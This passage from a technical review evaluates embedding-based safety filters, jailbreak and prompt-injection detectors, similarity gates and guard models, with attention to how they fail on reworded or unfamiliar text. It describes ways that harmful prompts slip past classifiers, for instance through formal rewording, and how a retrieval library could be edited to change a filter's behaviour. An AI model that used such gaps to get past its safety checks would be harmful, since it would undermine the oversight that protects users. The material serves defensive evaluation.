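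A head that has learned a shortcut can fail where search would succeed. Suppose most of the harmful training examples were tweets, and the head gives a weight of 20 to a coordinate that reflects informal style. Rewriting a harmful tweet in formal English lowers this coordinate by 0.2. The rewritten text still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, so a search engine would easily find it. But the head's score falls by 4, which takes the probability of harm from 88% to 12%. Fine-tuned models can have the same problem. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) blames features that stop working under shift for a fine-tuned safety classifier's drop in performance from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 on a competition's test data.

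To find out which problem a filter has, its builder can collect matched pairs of texts that share most of their wording but need opposite labels, then train a new head on some of the pairs and test it on others, preferably written by different people.

| Result on the matched pairs | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The new head fails too | The encoder has nearly erased the distinction | The encoder |
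| The new head works, but a cosine threshold fails | The distinction lies in a minor direction | Replace the threshold with a trained head |
| The new head works, but the existing head fails | The existing head uses a shortcut, or had too few contrasting examples | The training data |

### An audit of similarity gates

Agent software, in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps, often uses a cosine threshold to check whether two texts mean the same thing. Such a check, or gate, may compare a rewritten instruction with the original, delete duplicate documents, or determine whether to reuse a stored answer. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited several gates with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

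A gate in one production system was supposed to raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none, because their similarities all lay between 0.832 and 0.9997. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave 0.9608. The gate also passed all 15 rewrites that kept the meaning, so it had no effect on these texts.

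A better threshold would hardly have helped. Even the best one, which Frias chose on the test data, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of only 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5. The gate did worse when "must" was weakened to "should" or a quantity changed than when a sentence was negated. Its AUC was 0.43 to 0.44 for negation, but on the two sets of texts it was 0.000 and 0.125 for "should" and 0.160 and 0.067 for changed quantities. A test set that only inserts "not" would therefore miss the most serious errors.

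Frias traces the near-zero AUC mainly to how people write, although such a value could suggest that the embeddings represent meaning backwards. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. Word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words across the two texts) averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. Frias compared nine encoder configurations on two tasks using pairs with this imbalance. The AUC was 0.000 in 13 of the 18 results and at most 0.040 in the others.

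Frias then wrote four variants of each original, combining the same or opposite meaning with similar or different words. With word overlap held constant, the AUC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. Reversals now moved the embedding farther than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest encoders scored 0.79 to 0.90 at distinguishing reversals from paraphrases that shared as many words with the original. The production gate's encoder stayed near chance, at 0.535 and 0.440.

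Some encoders therefore represent a reversal strongly enough for plain cosine to detect it once wording is controlled for. Frias did not train a head on the production encoder's full vectors, so the audit does not show whether that encoder nearly erases the distinction or represents it in a minor direction.

A deployed gate, however, receives text with the natural imbalance. The best threshold for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for distantly worded pairs by a median of 0.26, but the gate applies a single threshold to both. Replacing the encoder with one of the strongest in the audit left the gate at chance. A logistic regression that combined the cosine with word overlap scored 0.750 on the texts used to fit it but 0.533, close to chance, on texts written separately, so testing it only on the first set would have missed the failure.

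The audit's ranking of encoders is provisional because it used only 10 pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, one annotator and one production system. The gates compare pairs of texts and do not detect harmful content. But a filter that flags anything close to a stored harmful example depends on the same measurement. Its errors would be the reverse of the gates' errors, with false alarms on texts that oppose the harm in similar words and misses on harmful texts in new words.

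### Comparing with harmless examples as well

Such a filter has a simple flaw that some algebra reveals. For vectors of length 1, the similarity to a stored harmful example *p* is *p* · *x*. The filter is therefore a linear head whose weights are fixed at *p*, and it gives weight to everything in that example, including the topic. If the operator also stores a harmless example *q* and compares the two similarities, the difference is

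$$p\cdot x-q\cdot x=(p-q)\cdot x$$

and whatever *p* and *q* have in common cancels out. With the two texts about an attack, *p* − *q* is (0, 0.28), which leaves only polarity. The filter now makes the same decisions as the trained head, without any training, but only because someone stored a harmless text very close to the harmful one.

In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) of NVIDIA made an early comparison of two ways to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model ignore its safety training. They used 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. Both methods used vectors from NV-Embed, an encoder built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. One method searched for the stored example nearest to a new prompt and gave the prompt that example's label, harmful or harmless. The other was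 a small neural network trained on the vectors.

The search method had an F1 of 0.793 and the neural network 0.824, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of jailbreaks caught. Search missed slightly fewer jailbreaks (12.0% against 13.1%) but flagged more harmless prompts (3.1% against 2.4%). Training a classifier thus modestly improved performance on familiar data, mostly by reducing false alarms.

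Galinkin and Sablotny did not run vector search on their two outside datasets, so the comparison doesn't extend to unfamiliar data. They tested two random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, each on vectors from a different encoder. The forests had almost the same F1 on familiar prompts, 0.833 and 0.824. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, one missed 81% of the jailbreaks and the other missed 30%. Part of that gap comes from how readily each flagged prompts, since their false-positive rates were 0.2% and 4.6%, respectively. The forest that missed 81% had an F1 of 0.960 on the other outside dataset, JailbreakHub, but those prompts come from the same research collection as most of the training data.

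Prototypes develop the idea of storing examples from both classes. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, first fine-tuned an encoder to move texts with the same safety label together and texts with different labels apart. Harm thus enters the loss directly, unlike in ordinary retrieval training. They then sorted each class into clusters and stored the average of each cluster as a prototype. A new text receives the probability of harm

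$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_b-d_h)/T}}$$

where *d_h* and *d_b* are its cosine distances to the nearest harmful and harmless prototypes, and *T* is a constant chosen on validation data. With one prototype per class, this is a logistic regression whose weights come from the difference between the prototypes.

On familiar data, prototypes did nearly as well as a logistic regression head on the same fine-tuned encoder. Prototypes were 94.1% accurate, compared with 94.4% for the head, on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and 80.5% accurate, compared with 82.2%, on BeaverTails, a set of questions with answers. Prototypes also needed 66–75% fewer labelled examples, because the head had its own training set.

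However, the prototypes depended more on the encoder's geometry than the head did. Contrastive fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 9 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 13 for the head. When Qiu and Li added a training stage that split harmful texts into tighter subgroups, the prototypes' AUC on BeaverTails fell from 0.877 to 0.833. The head's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.885, probably because a head can learn new weights to suit the changed geometry.

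Qiu and Li present prototypes as more robust to unfamiliar data. They trained on each of four datasets and tested on the other three, which makes 12 transfers.

| Average over 12 transfers | Logistic regression head | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| Harmful texts missed | 16.7% | 26.1% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 47.3% | 32.6% |

The AUCs are almost equal, so most of the difference in accuracy comes from where the threshold falls. Three transfers account for about nine-tenths of the prototypes' total advantage. All three start from TomGibbs, the smallest dataset, and the head flagged 72–91% of harmless texts in them. Over the other nine transfers, prototypes lead by an average of only 0.2 points. Neither method would be usable on unfamiliar traffic at these thresholds, since even the prototypes flag a third of harmless texts. Prototypes are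 therefore easier to justify for saving labels than for protecting against shift.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders on implicit hate speech

Implicit hate speech expresses prejudice through sarcasm, stereotypes or coded terms, so a classifier has few openly abusive words to rely on. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, tested whether general-purpose embeddings can detect it. They added a small two-layer network to each encoder and trained either that network alone or both together.

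Their training data included the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), a set of tweets from US extremist groups. They then tested the classifiers on three other datasets. SBIC has posts from Reddit and Twitter, DynaHate has text that people wrote to fool a classifier, and ToxiGen has machine-written statements about minorities. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on IHC.

| Classifier | IHC | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
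|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, frozen | 77.0 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| E5, fine-tuned | 82.4 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 71.3 |
| NV-Embed, frozen | 83.8 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 77.3 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 84.0 | 77.2 | 73.6 | 85.1 |

Cheremetiev and colleagues conclude that freezing NV-Embed is very harmful across datasets compared with fine-tuning it, but that frozen NV-Embed is still a better choice across datasets than fine-tuned E5. Both conclusions are correct. On unfamiliar datasets, frozen NV-Embed scores 4 to 8 points lower than fine-tuned NV-Embed but 4 to 6 points higher than fine-tuned E5. After training on SBIC, frozen NV-Embed beats fine-tuned E5 on all three unfamiliar datasets, although fine-tuned E5 does better on SBIC itself.

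In the second comparison, the encoders differ in size as well as in whether they are frozen, since NV-Embed has 7 billion parameters and E5 has 560 million. E5 processed 1,225 texts per second in the study, compared with 184 for NV-Embed. A team that runs an encoder only for moderation might accept E5's lower accuracy for that speed, while one that already computes NV-Embed vectors for search can add a classifier head to the frozen encoder with almost no extra computation.

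Freezing NV-Embed lowered its score on IHC by only 0.2 points, so nearly all of the loss would have gone unnoticed in a test on familiar data. The frozen vectors evidently held enough information to classify IHC tweets, but the head trained on them transferred less well than the fine-tuned model. This is consistent with the head relying on features peculiar to the training data. The datasets also define hate differently, and SBIC's labels are based on offensiveness, so some of the loss would occur with any classifier.

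DynaHate gives some evidence of a weakness in the encoder itself. When Cheremetiev and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, freezing NV-Embed instead of fine-tuning it lowered scores by 1.4 points or less on IHC, SBIC and ToxiGen, but by 6.9 points on DynaHate. Many DynaHate posts are slight edits of other posts, made to flip the label. General-purpose embeddings tend to represent such edits weakly, and fine-tuning may have strengthened that representation. The gap could also arise because DynaHate's examples were chosen for being difficult.

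Even with the best encoder, NV-Embed, the classifier relied on topic and tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful. Developers who fine-tune an encoder therefore still need harmless examples on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

### Class-RAG, a classifier that depends on retrieval

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen et al., 2024) describes a system from Meta in which a retrieval failure can reach the classifier directly. An encoder embeds the user's prompt, and the system retrieves the two nearest safe prompts and the two nearest unsafe ones from a library of labelled examples. A fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters takes the prompt, these four examples and their explanations as input, and outputs the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

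According to Chen and colleagues, an operator can respond to a new kind of harm faster by adding examples to the library, which takes minutes to hours, than by retraining a model, which takes days to weeks.

Chen and colleagues trained the system on CoPro, a dataset of prompts for image generators, and it ranked CoPro's test prompts perfectly. On I2P++, another set of image prompts, its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.229, while a similar language model without retrieval scored 0.165. The system's score rose to 0.791 after they added 1,691 examples from two outside datasets, one of them I2P++ itself. An average score that also covers slightly edited prompts rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with 212 new examples and to 0.677 with all 1,691.

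These gains show that the system can adapt to a new dataset when given a few hundred labelled examples, but not that it copes with unfamiliar text without them. I2P++ may also make adaptation look easier than it is. Its unsafe items are prompts for an image generator, and its safe items are captions of ordinary photographs, which its creators assumed to be harmless. The retrieved examples could teach the model to recognise captions, which would help little on real traffic.

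In another experiment, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The classifier then changed its decision from safe to unsafe for 99.5% of the safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe for only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying language model. If wrong labels or poorly matched examples have a similar effect in deployment, they will cause many more false alarms than misses. Anyone who can edit the library can change the classifier's behaviour without touching its weights, so additions need the same review and testing as a new model.

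The choice of encoder matters mainly when the text contains errors. Chen and colleagues replaced their retrieval encoder, DRAGON, with one trained on moderation data. Both versions scored perfectly on unedited CoPro prompts. On prompts with simulated typing errors, the system scored 0.877 with DRAGON and 0.789 with the other encoder. Both versions used the same type of classifying model, so worse retrieval probably explains the lower score.

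### The missing comparison

No known study uses the same shifted texts to measure how much performance an encoder loses in retrieval and how much a safety classifier built on that encoder loses. Li and colleagues measured retrieval under edits to the query, while *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) measured a safety classifier under simulated changes to its embeddings.

The nearest match is *PTEB* (2025), which uses a language model to paraphrase the texts in embedding benchmarks. It reports results for five encoders on classification and retrieval. The classification task, Banking77, is to sort bank customers' questions by what the customer wants, and the retrieval task, ArguAna, is to find counterarguments.

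| Encoder | Change on Banking77 (points) | Change on ArguAna (points) |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | −6.33 | −0.44 |
| EmbeddingGemma | −4.67 | +3.40 |
| mxbai | −5.80 | −3.75 |
| E5-Mistral | −6.09 | −3.75 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | −6.08 | −1.96 |
| Average | −5.79 | −1.30 |

Every encoder lost more in classification than in retrieval, and the encoder with the largest classification loss had one of the smallest retrieval losses. Retrieval robustness alone may therefore be a poor guide to choosing an encoder for a classifier. These results don't show that classifiers are generally more fragile, because the two tasks use different texts and different measures. They also may not carry over to safety filters, which often have two categories, whereas Banking77 has 77, many of them similar.

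*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested one family of image–text encoders on retrieval and classification after training them to withstand small changes in spelling. More of this training made retrieval more robust but slightly worse on unedited queries, and classification showed a similar trade-off. Changing the encoder itself can thus make both tasks more robust, but the study's classifiers were used to sort ordinary images, not to detect harm.

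An operator can run the missing comparison on labelled texts from the filter's own traffic. For each text and its edited version, the operator records whether a search with the original still finds the edited version in a large pool, and how far the head's score moves. The ratio

$$\frac{|w\cdot\Delta|}{\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|}$$

gives the share of the embedding's movement that lies along the head's weights. If retrieval losses and changes in the score rise and fall together across many kinds of edit, retrieval benchmarks can help the operator choose the next encoder. If they don't, the operator has to compare encoders by testing the classifier itself.

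## Testing on datasets the classifier has never seen

Most developers test a classifier only on data from the same sources as its training data. They shuffle all their labelled data, train on most of it and test on the rest. In cross-validation, they divide the shuffled data into several parts, often five, and use each part once as the test set. Either method would have hidden the drop in performance caused by freezing NV-Embed.

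### Why random splits mislead

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmful questions from a forum and 1,000 harmless business emails. Every email has a line starting with "Subject:", and no question does. The rule "flag anything without a subject line" has nothing to do with harm, but it labels every item correctly, both in training and in any random test sample of the same data. On new forum questions, half of them harmful, the rule flags everything, so its accuracy is 50% and its AUC is 0.5. It also misses every harmful email. A logistic regression head trained on these data would behave much the same way. Once it can separate the classes by format, using evidence of harm as well hardly lowers the training loss, so it puts most of its weight on format.

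Public safety datasets resemble this toy case. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them harmful. The harmful prompts include direct requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model processes, such as an email. Fomin merged two datasets that share a setup, leaving 17 for most tests. Of these, six are entirely harmful, five are entirely harmless and six are mixed. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, but the datasets and evaluation code are public, so others can repeat the tests.

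A program could score each prompt using only the share of harmful prompts in the dataset it came from. Given the sizes of these datasets and their shares of harmful prompts, this program would label 90% of the prompts correctly and reach an AUC of about 0.97. A classifier with an AUC of 0.97 in cross-validation on these data may therefore have learned nothing about harm.

### The procedure

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) takes this advantage away, because the classifier has no training examples from the source on which it is tested. Fomin did not invent the method, which researchers in other fields use under the name leave-one-domain-out, but applied it to classifiers of harmful prompts. A developer can carry it out in six steps:

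1. Gather datasets that differ in subject, format and origin, and include harmful and harmless items of each format where possible.
2. Remove near-duplicates across datasets, and merge datasets that share a template.
3. Hold out one dataset and train on all the others.
4. Choose the layer, the threshold and every other setting from the training datasets alone.
5. Score the held-out dataset once, then return to step 3 with the next one.
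6. Report the result for each dataset separately, next to any average.

Duplicates matter because holding out a dataset does not remove copies of its texts from the others. In Fomin's audit, 10.5% of the texts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts such as common instructions. This probably makes the results for the harmless datasets look a little too good. A cosine threshold is a convenient way to find near-duplicates, but it can also match pairs with opposite labels. The developer should keep those pairs, preferably together in one dataset.

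Related datasets cause a similar problem even without shared texts. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of direct harmful requests. Fomin's classifier caught 71.1% of their prompts on average when one of them remained in training, but only 44.6% when Fomin held out both. The average accuracy over all the data fell by only 2.6 points, so the drop was hard to see in the overall figure. A developer whose filter may encounter a new kind of harm should therefore also hold out whole categories.

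Choosing the layer can also leak information from the test data. Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and token position on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and average accuracy under LODO ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%. On BIPIA, a set of prompt injections, accuracy was 7.4% at layer 19 and 63.1% at layer 31. Picking the best combination from these scores uses the held-out labels. Fomin selected layers this way when comparing language models, so those LODO results are probably slightly too high.

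The remedy is a second round of LODO inside the first. With dataset *i* held out, the developer also holds out each remaining dataset *j* in turn, then picks the layer with the best average score on these datasets. The classifier trained without *i* and *j* can be reused when *j* is the outer held-out dataset and *i* the inner one, so 17 datasets require 136 classifiers per candidate layer. This is practical for logistic regression, which takes minutes per classifier at most, but rarely for a guard model.

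In Fomin's tests, the threshold that gave the best F1 on a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Over all held-out data, lowering the threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848, but finding that value requires the held-out labels. A developer has to set the threshold on other data and accept the resulting false-positive rate.

Separate results for each dataset also show uncertainty more accurately. Fomin reports an AUC of 0.912 under LODO, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915. That interval is narrow because it is calculated from a sample of 105,000 prompts. To estimate how the classifier will do on a new source, the relevant sample is the 17 datasets. Accuracy across them averages 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, and ranges from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions.

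### Test sets with only one class

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. AUC can't be computed on any of these alone, because it compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. Accuracy is still defined, but on an entirely harmful dataset it equals the TPR at one threshold, so a filter that flags everything scores 100%. In Fomin's comparison, a ready-made detector from the company deepset caught at least 96% of the prompts in each harmful category tested, but it also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

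Fomin's solution is to pool the scores from all the held-out datasets and compute one AUC. If dataset *i* has *m*ᵢ of the *M* harmful items and dataset *j* has *n*ⱼ of the *N* harmless ones, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_i\sum_j\frac{m_i}{M}\cdot\frac{n_j}{N}\,A_{ij}$$

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the probability that a random harmful item from *i* scores above a random harmless item from *j*. Large datasets dominate the sum. The scores being compared also come from different classifiers, since the one that scored *i* trained without *i* and the one that scored *j* trained without *j*. If the former gives a harmful prompt 0.4 and the latter gives a harmless prompt 0.5, the pair counts as an error, even though each classifier might have ranked the two correctly. The pooled figure therefore mixes errors of ranking with differences in scale between classifiers.

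A shared harmless set avoids the mixing. The developer keeps one collection of harmless texts out of training in every round and lets the same classifier *f*₋ᵢ score it together with the held-out dataset:

$$\text{AUC}_i=P\big(f_{-i}(x)>f_{-i}(h)\big)$$

Here *x* is a random harmful item from dataset *i* and *h* is a random item from the shared set. Each harmful dataset then has its own AUC and TPR at 1% FPR. The shared texts have to resemble the harmful ones in format, or the comparison repeats the toy case, because harmful questions are easier to tell from emails than from harmless questions on the same subjects. If the shared set is large enough, the developer can use half of it to set the threshold and the other half to check the FPR.

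### From 0.996 to 0.912

Fomin's main classifier is an activation probe that applies logistic regression to the last-layer hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets from the same sources as the training data, but 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. The pattern held for three other language models.

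| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC under LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. Cross-validation didn't show which model would transfer best, since all four scored at least 0.996. Results on single datasets depended on the model even more. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. A developer who changes the underlying model therefore can't assume that the old model's LODO results apply to the new one.

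Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison of accuracy with and without training data from the same source.

| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy, source seen in training | Accuracy under LODO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
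| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. Accuracy on SafeGuard barely drops, perhaps because other datasets contain similar prompts. The false-positive rate on Enron, a collection of real business emails, rises from 0.8% to 17.4%, which would make the filter unusable in an email assistant.

Single-class datasets widen the gap, but it remains without them. Fomin repeated the comparison on the mixed datasets, where recognising the source does not give away the label. Without BIPIA, which is 95% harmful, the gap averaged 12.5 points across the remaining five, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. With BIPIA, the average was 41.1 points. A classifier can also score well in cross-validation by learning patterns within a mixed dataset, such as a phrase that one author used in all the harmful prompts.

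Even with an AUC of 0.912, the probe raises more false alarms than most filters can tolerate. When Fomin set the threshold so that the probe flagged 3% of the harmless prompts, it caught between 54% and 88% of the harmful ones, depending on their category. At an FPR of 0.4%, it caught between 12% and 46%. Fomin chose these thresholds on the same harmless datasets used to measure the FPR, so a threshold chosen beforehand would probably produce a different FPR from the intended one.

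A classifier can also rank examples well but have a badly placed threshold. Gemma-3-27B had the highest AUC under LODO, yet Fomin's two probes on it were only 68.3% and 76.2% accurate, compared with 81.8% for the main probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Most likely, the scores on new datasets were in a reasonable order but had shifted as a group. Even a small amount of new labelled data from the target source can correct such a shift without a new classifier.

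### Looking for shortcuts

To check whether the vectors reveal a prompt's source, Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same hidden states as the probe and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. Researchers use these features because many correspond to a recognisable theme, such as role-play or chemistry. Any developer can run the same check in a few minutes, and a high score is a warning that cross-validation results will overstate accuracy on new datasets.

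A high score does not mean that the safety classifier uses this information. Fomin therefore looked for features whose weight depends on the presence of one dataset. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on everything and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention of 1 means that removing any single dataset doesn't lower the feature's weight. A value near 0 means that removing one dataset eliminates almost all of the weight, and a negative value means that the weight changes sign. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed a single dataset.

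Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. Eight of the 14 were about as common in harmless prompts as in harmful ones. The other six were clearly more common in harmful prompts, so simply comparing frequencies would not have identified them as shortcuts. The percentage depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

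Low retention is a reason to inspect a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is unrelated to harm. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. Weight can also move between two features that carry nearly the same information, without changing what the classifier detects.

In Fomin's own experiment, deleting all the identified shortcuts changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently made up for the loss, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The probe's direction provides better evidence. Of the length of its weight vector, 9.2% lies in the 16 directions that best identify the dataset, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Signals of source and harm therefore partly share the same directions, which may be why none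 of the seven standard repairs Fomin tried closed the gap. LODO still measures how much performance a classifier loses on new sources, whatever the cause.

### Two training datasets and nearly no transfer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on just one harmless dataset, Alpaca (ordinary instructions), and one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes used the last hidden state of seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Every probe was more than 98% accurate on held-out items from the same two datasets.

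Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on Dolly, which contains harmless prompts, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful ones. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly and by 56 to 99 points on the other two. Wang and colleagues report the range as 15 to 99 points, but their detailed results include smaller falls. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, which is the right label for Dolly but the wrong one for HarmBench and AdvBench. Using a larger language model did not consistently help, and the probes did worse with Llama-3.1-70B than with Llama-3.1-8B on both harmful datasets.

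All three test sets contain a single class, so the study reports no AUC. Its published figures still mostly rule out the possibility that the drops come only from a misplaced threshold, with the prompts still ranked correctly. The probes flagged between 5% and 21% of Dolly, and raising the threshold to flag only 1% could not increase the number of harmful prompts caught. At 1% FPR on Dolly, no probe would therefore catch more than 31% of HarmBench or 43% of AdvBench. One of the probes on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so it would catch no HarmBench prompts at any FPR below 10%.

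Variety in the training data seems to explain part of the difference between Fomin's results and those of Wang and colleagues. Both studies include probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin's, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on two datasets caught at most 41.7% and 29.0%. The studies differ in other details, and Fomin's result on AdvBench benefited from having HarmBench in the training data. Still, a developer who can collect more labels should probably get them from new sources before adding examples from old ones.

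To test what the probes react to, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A request about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts from XSTest that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. The training data contained no harmless prompts of either kind, so the probes were not trained to distinguish them from harmful ones.

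When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on the phrasing of instructions. But these probes label most unfamiliar text harmless, and rewording makes a prompt less familiar, which would explain the result more simply. To separate the two explanations, one would also have to reword the harmful originals and see whether the probes still catch them.

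The language models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on both harmless and harmful datasets. The models can therefore distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones, even though probes trained on two datasets fail to do so from the last hidden state.

### Word counts as a control

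Wang and colleagues compared their probes with a method that uses no language model at all. Naive Bayes counts the words in a text and computes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}+\sum_k n_k\log\frac{P(k\mid\text{harmful})}{P(k\mid\text{harmless})}$$

where *n*ₖ is the number of times word *k* occurs and the probabilities come from counts in the training data. This is a linear head with word counts in place of an embedding. It knows nothing about grammar or meaning, and "the man bit the dog" gets the same score as "the dog bit the man".

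Naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate when tested on the datasets it had trained on, and more than 95% accurate on most combinations. The probes' scores of over 98% are therefore weak evidence that the hidden states contribute anything. Probes on the hidden states after the first layer, where the language model has done hardly any processing, were also 94% to 98% accurate. These results don't prove that the probes rely on the same words as naive Bayes, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

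Every evaluation of an embedding classifier should include a text-only baseline of this kind, trained and tested on exactly the same splits. It takes minutes to run on an ordinary computer. If it matches the embedding classifier on a random split, vocabulary alone solves the task, and that split is useless for judging the embedding. The comparison under LODO is the important one. An embedding classifier that clearly beats word counts there has learned something that transfers. If the two perform equally well, the operator might as well deploy whichever is cheaper to run. Another baseline that uses only the text's length, punctuation and layout can show whether format separates the classes.

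The existing studies do not make this comparison. Wang and colleagues report their word-count results only for familiar datasets, and Fomin compares the probe with guard models but not with word counts. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, include a baseline that weights each word by its rarity. Features from sparse autoencoders often outperform it on safety tasks, but those results come from five-fold cross-validation, not from tests on unseen datasets.

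### Guard models on newly written prompts

LODO requires retraining the classifier without each dataset, which is impossible for someone who buys or downloads a finished guard model. The developer may also have trained the model on the benchmarks that a buyer would use to test it. The alternative is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones.

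These two figures are not directly comparable, because about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A model that rarely flags anything will look much worse on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young also reports the share of all harmful prompts that each model caught. From this we can calculate separate shares for the public and new prompts, but only as ranges, because the paper does not state how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model labelled correctly.

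| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

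The correction changes the results for some models. LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to lose 26 points on new prompts, but it catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the new and public sets, so its apparent loss comes from the different mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B and Nemotron-Safety-8B do catch a far smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set than in the public one.

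Young singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small gap and recommends judging guard models by how well they generalise, but a small gap alone is a poor reason to choose a model. Granite catches only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flags 34% of the harmless ones, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard-8B. A fair comparison would measure how many harmful prompts each model catches at the same false positive rate.

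The cause of the gaps is uncertain. The models may have trained on some of the public prompts or adapted to the style of public benchmarks. Young also designed the new prompts to be difficult, so they may just be harder. There are only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about 8 points. The paper states a total of 1,445 prompts, and the accuracy figures fit that number, but the listed sources add up to 1,545. A buyer who repeats the test can separate novelty from difficulty by writing some new prompts that are as plain as the public ones, since difficulty would not explain why the model misses those as well.

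### New languages

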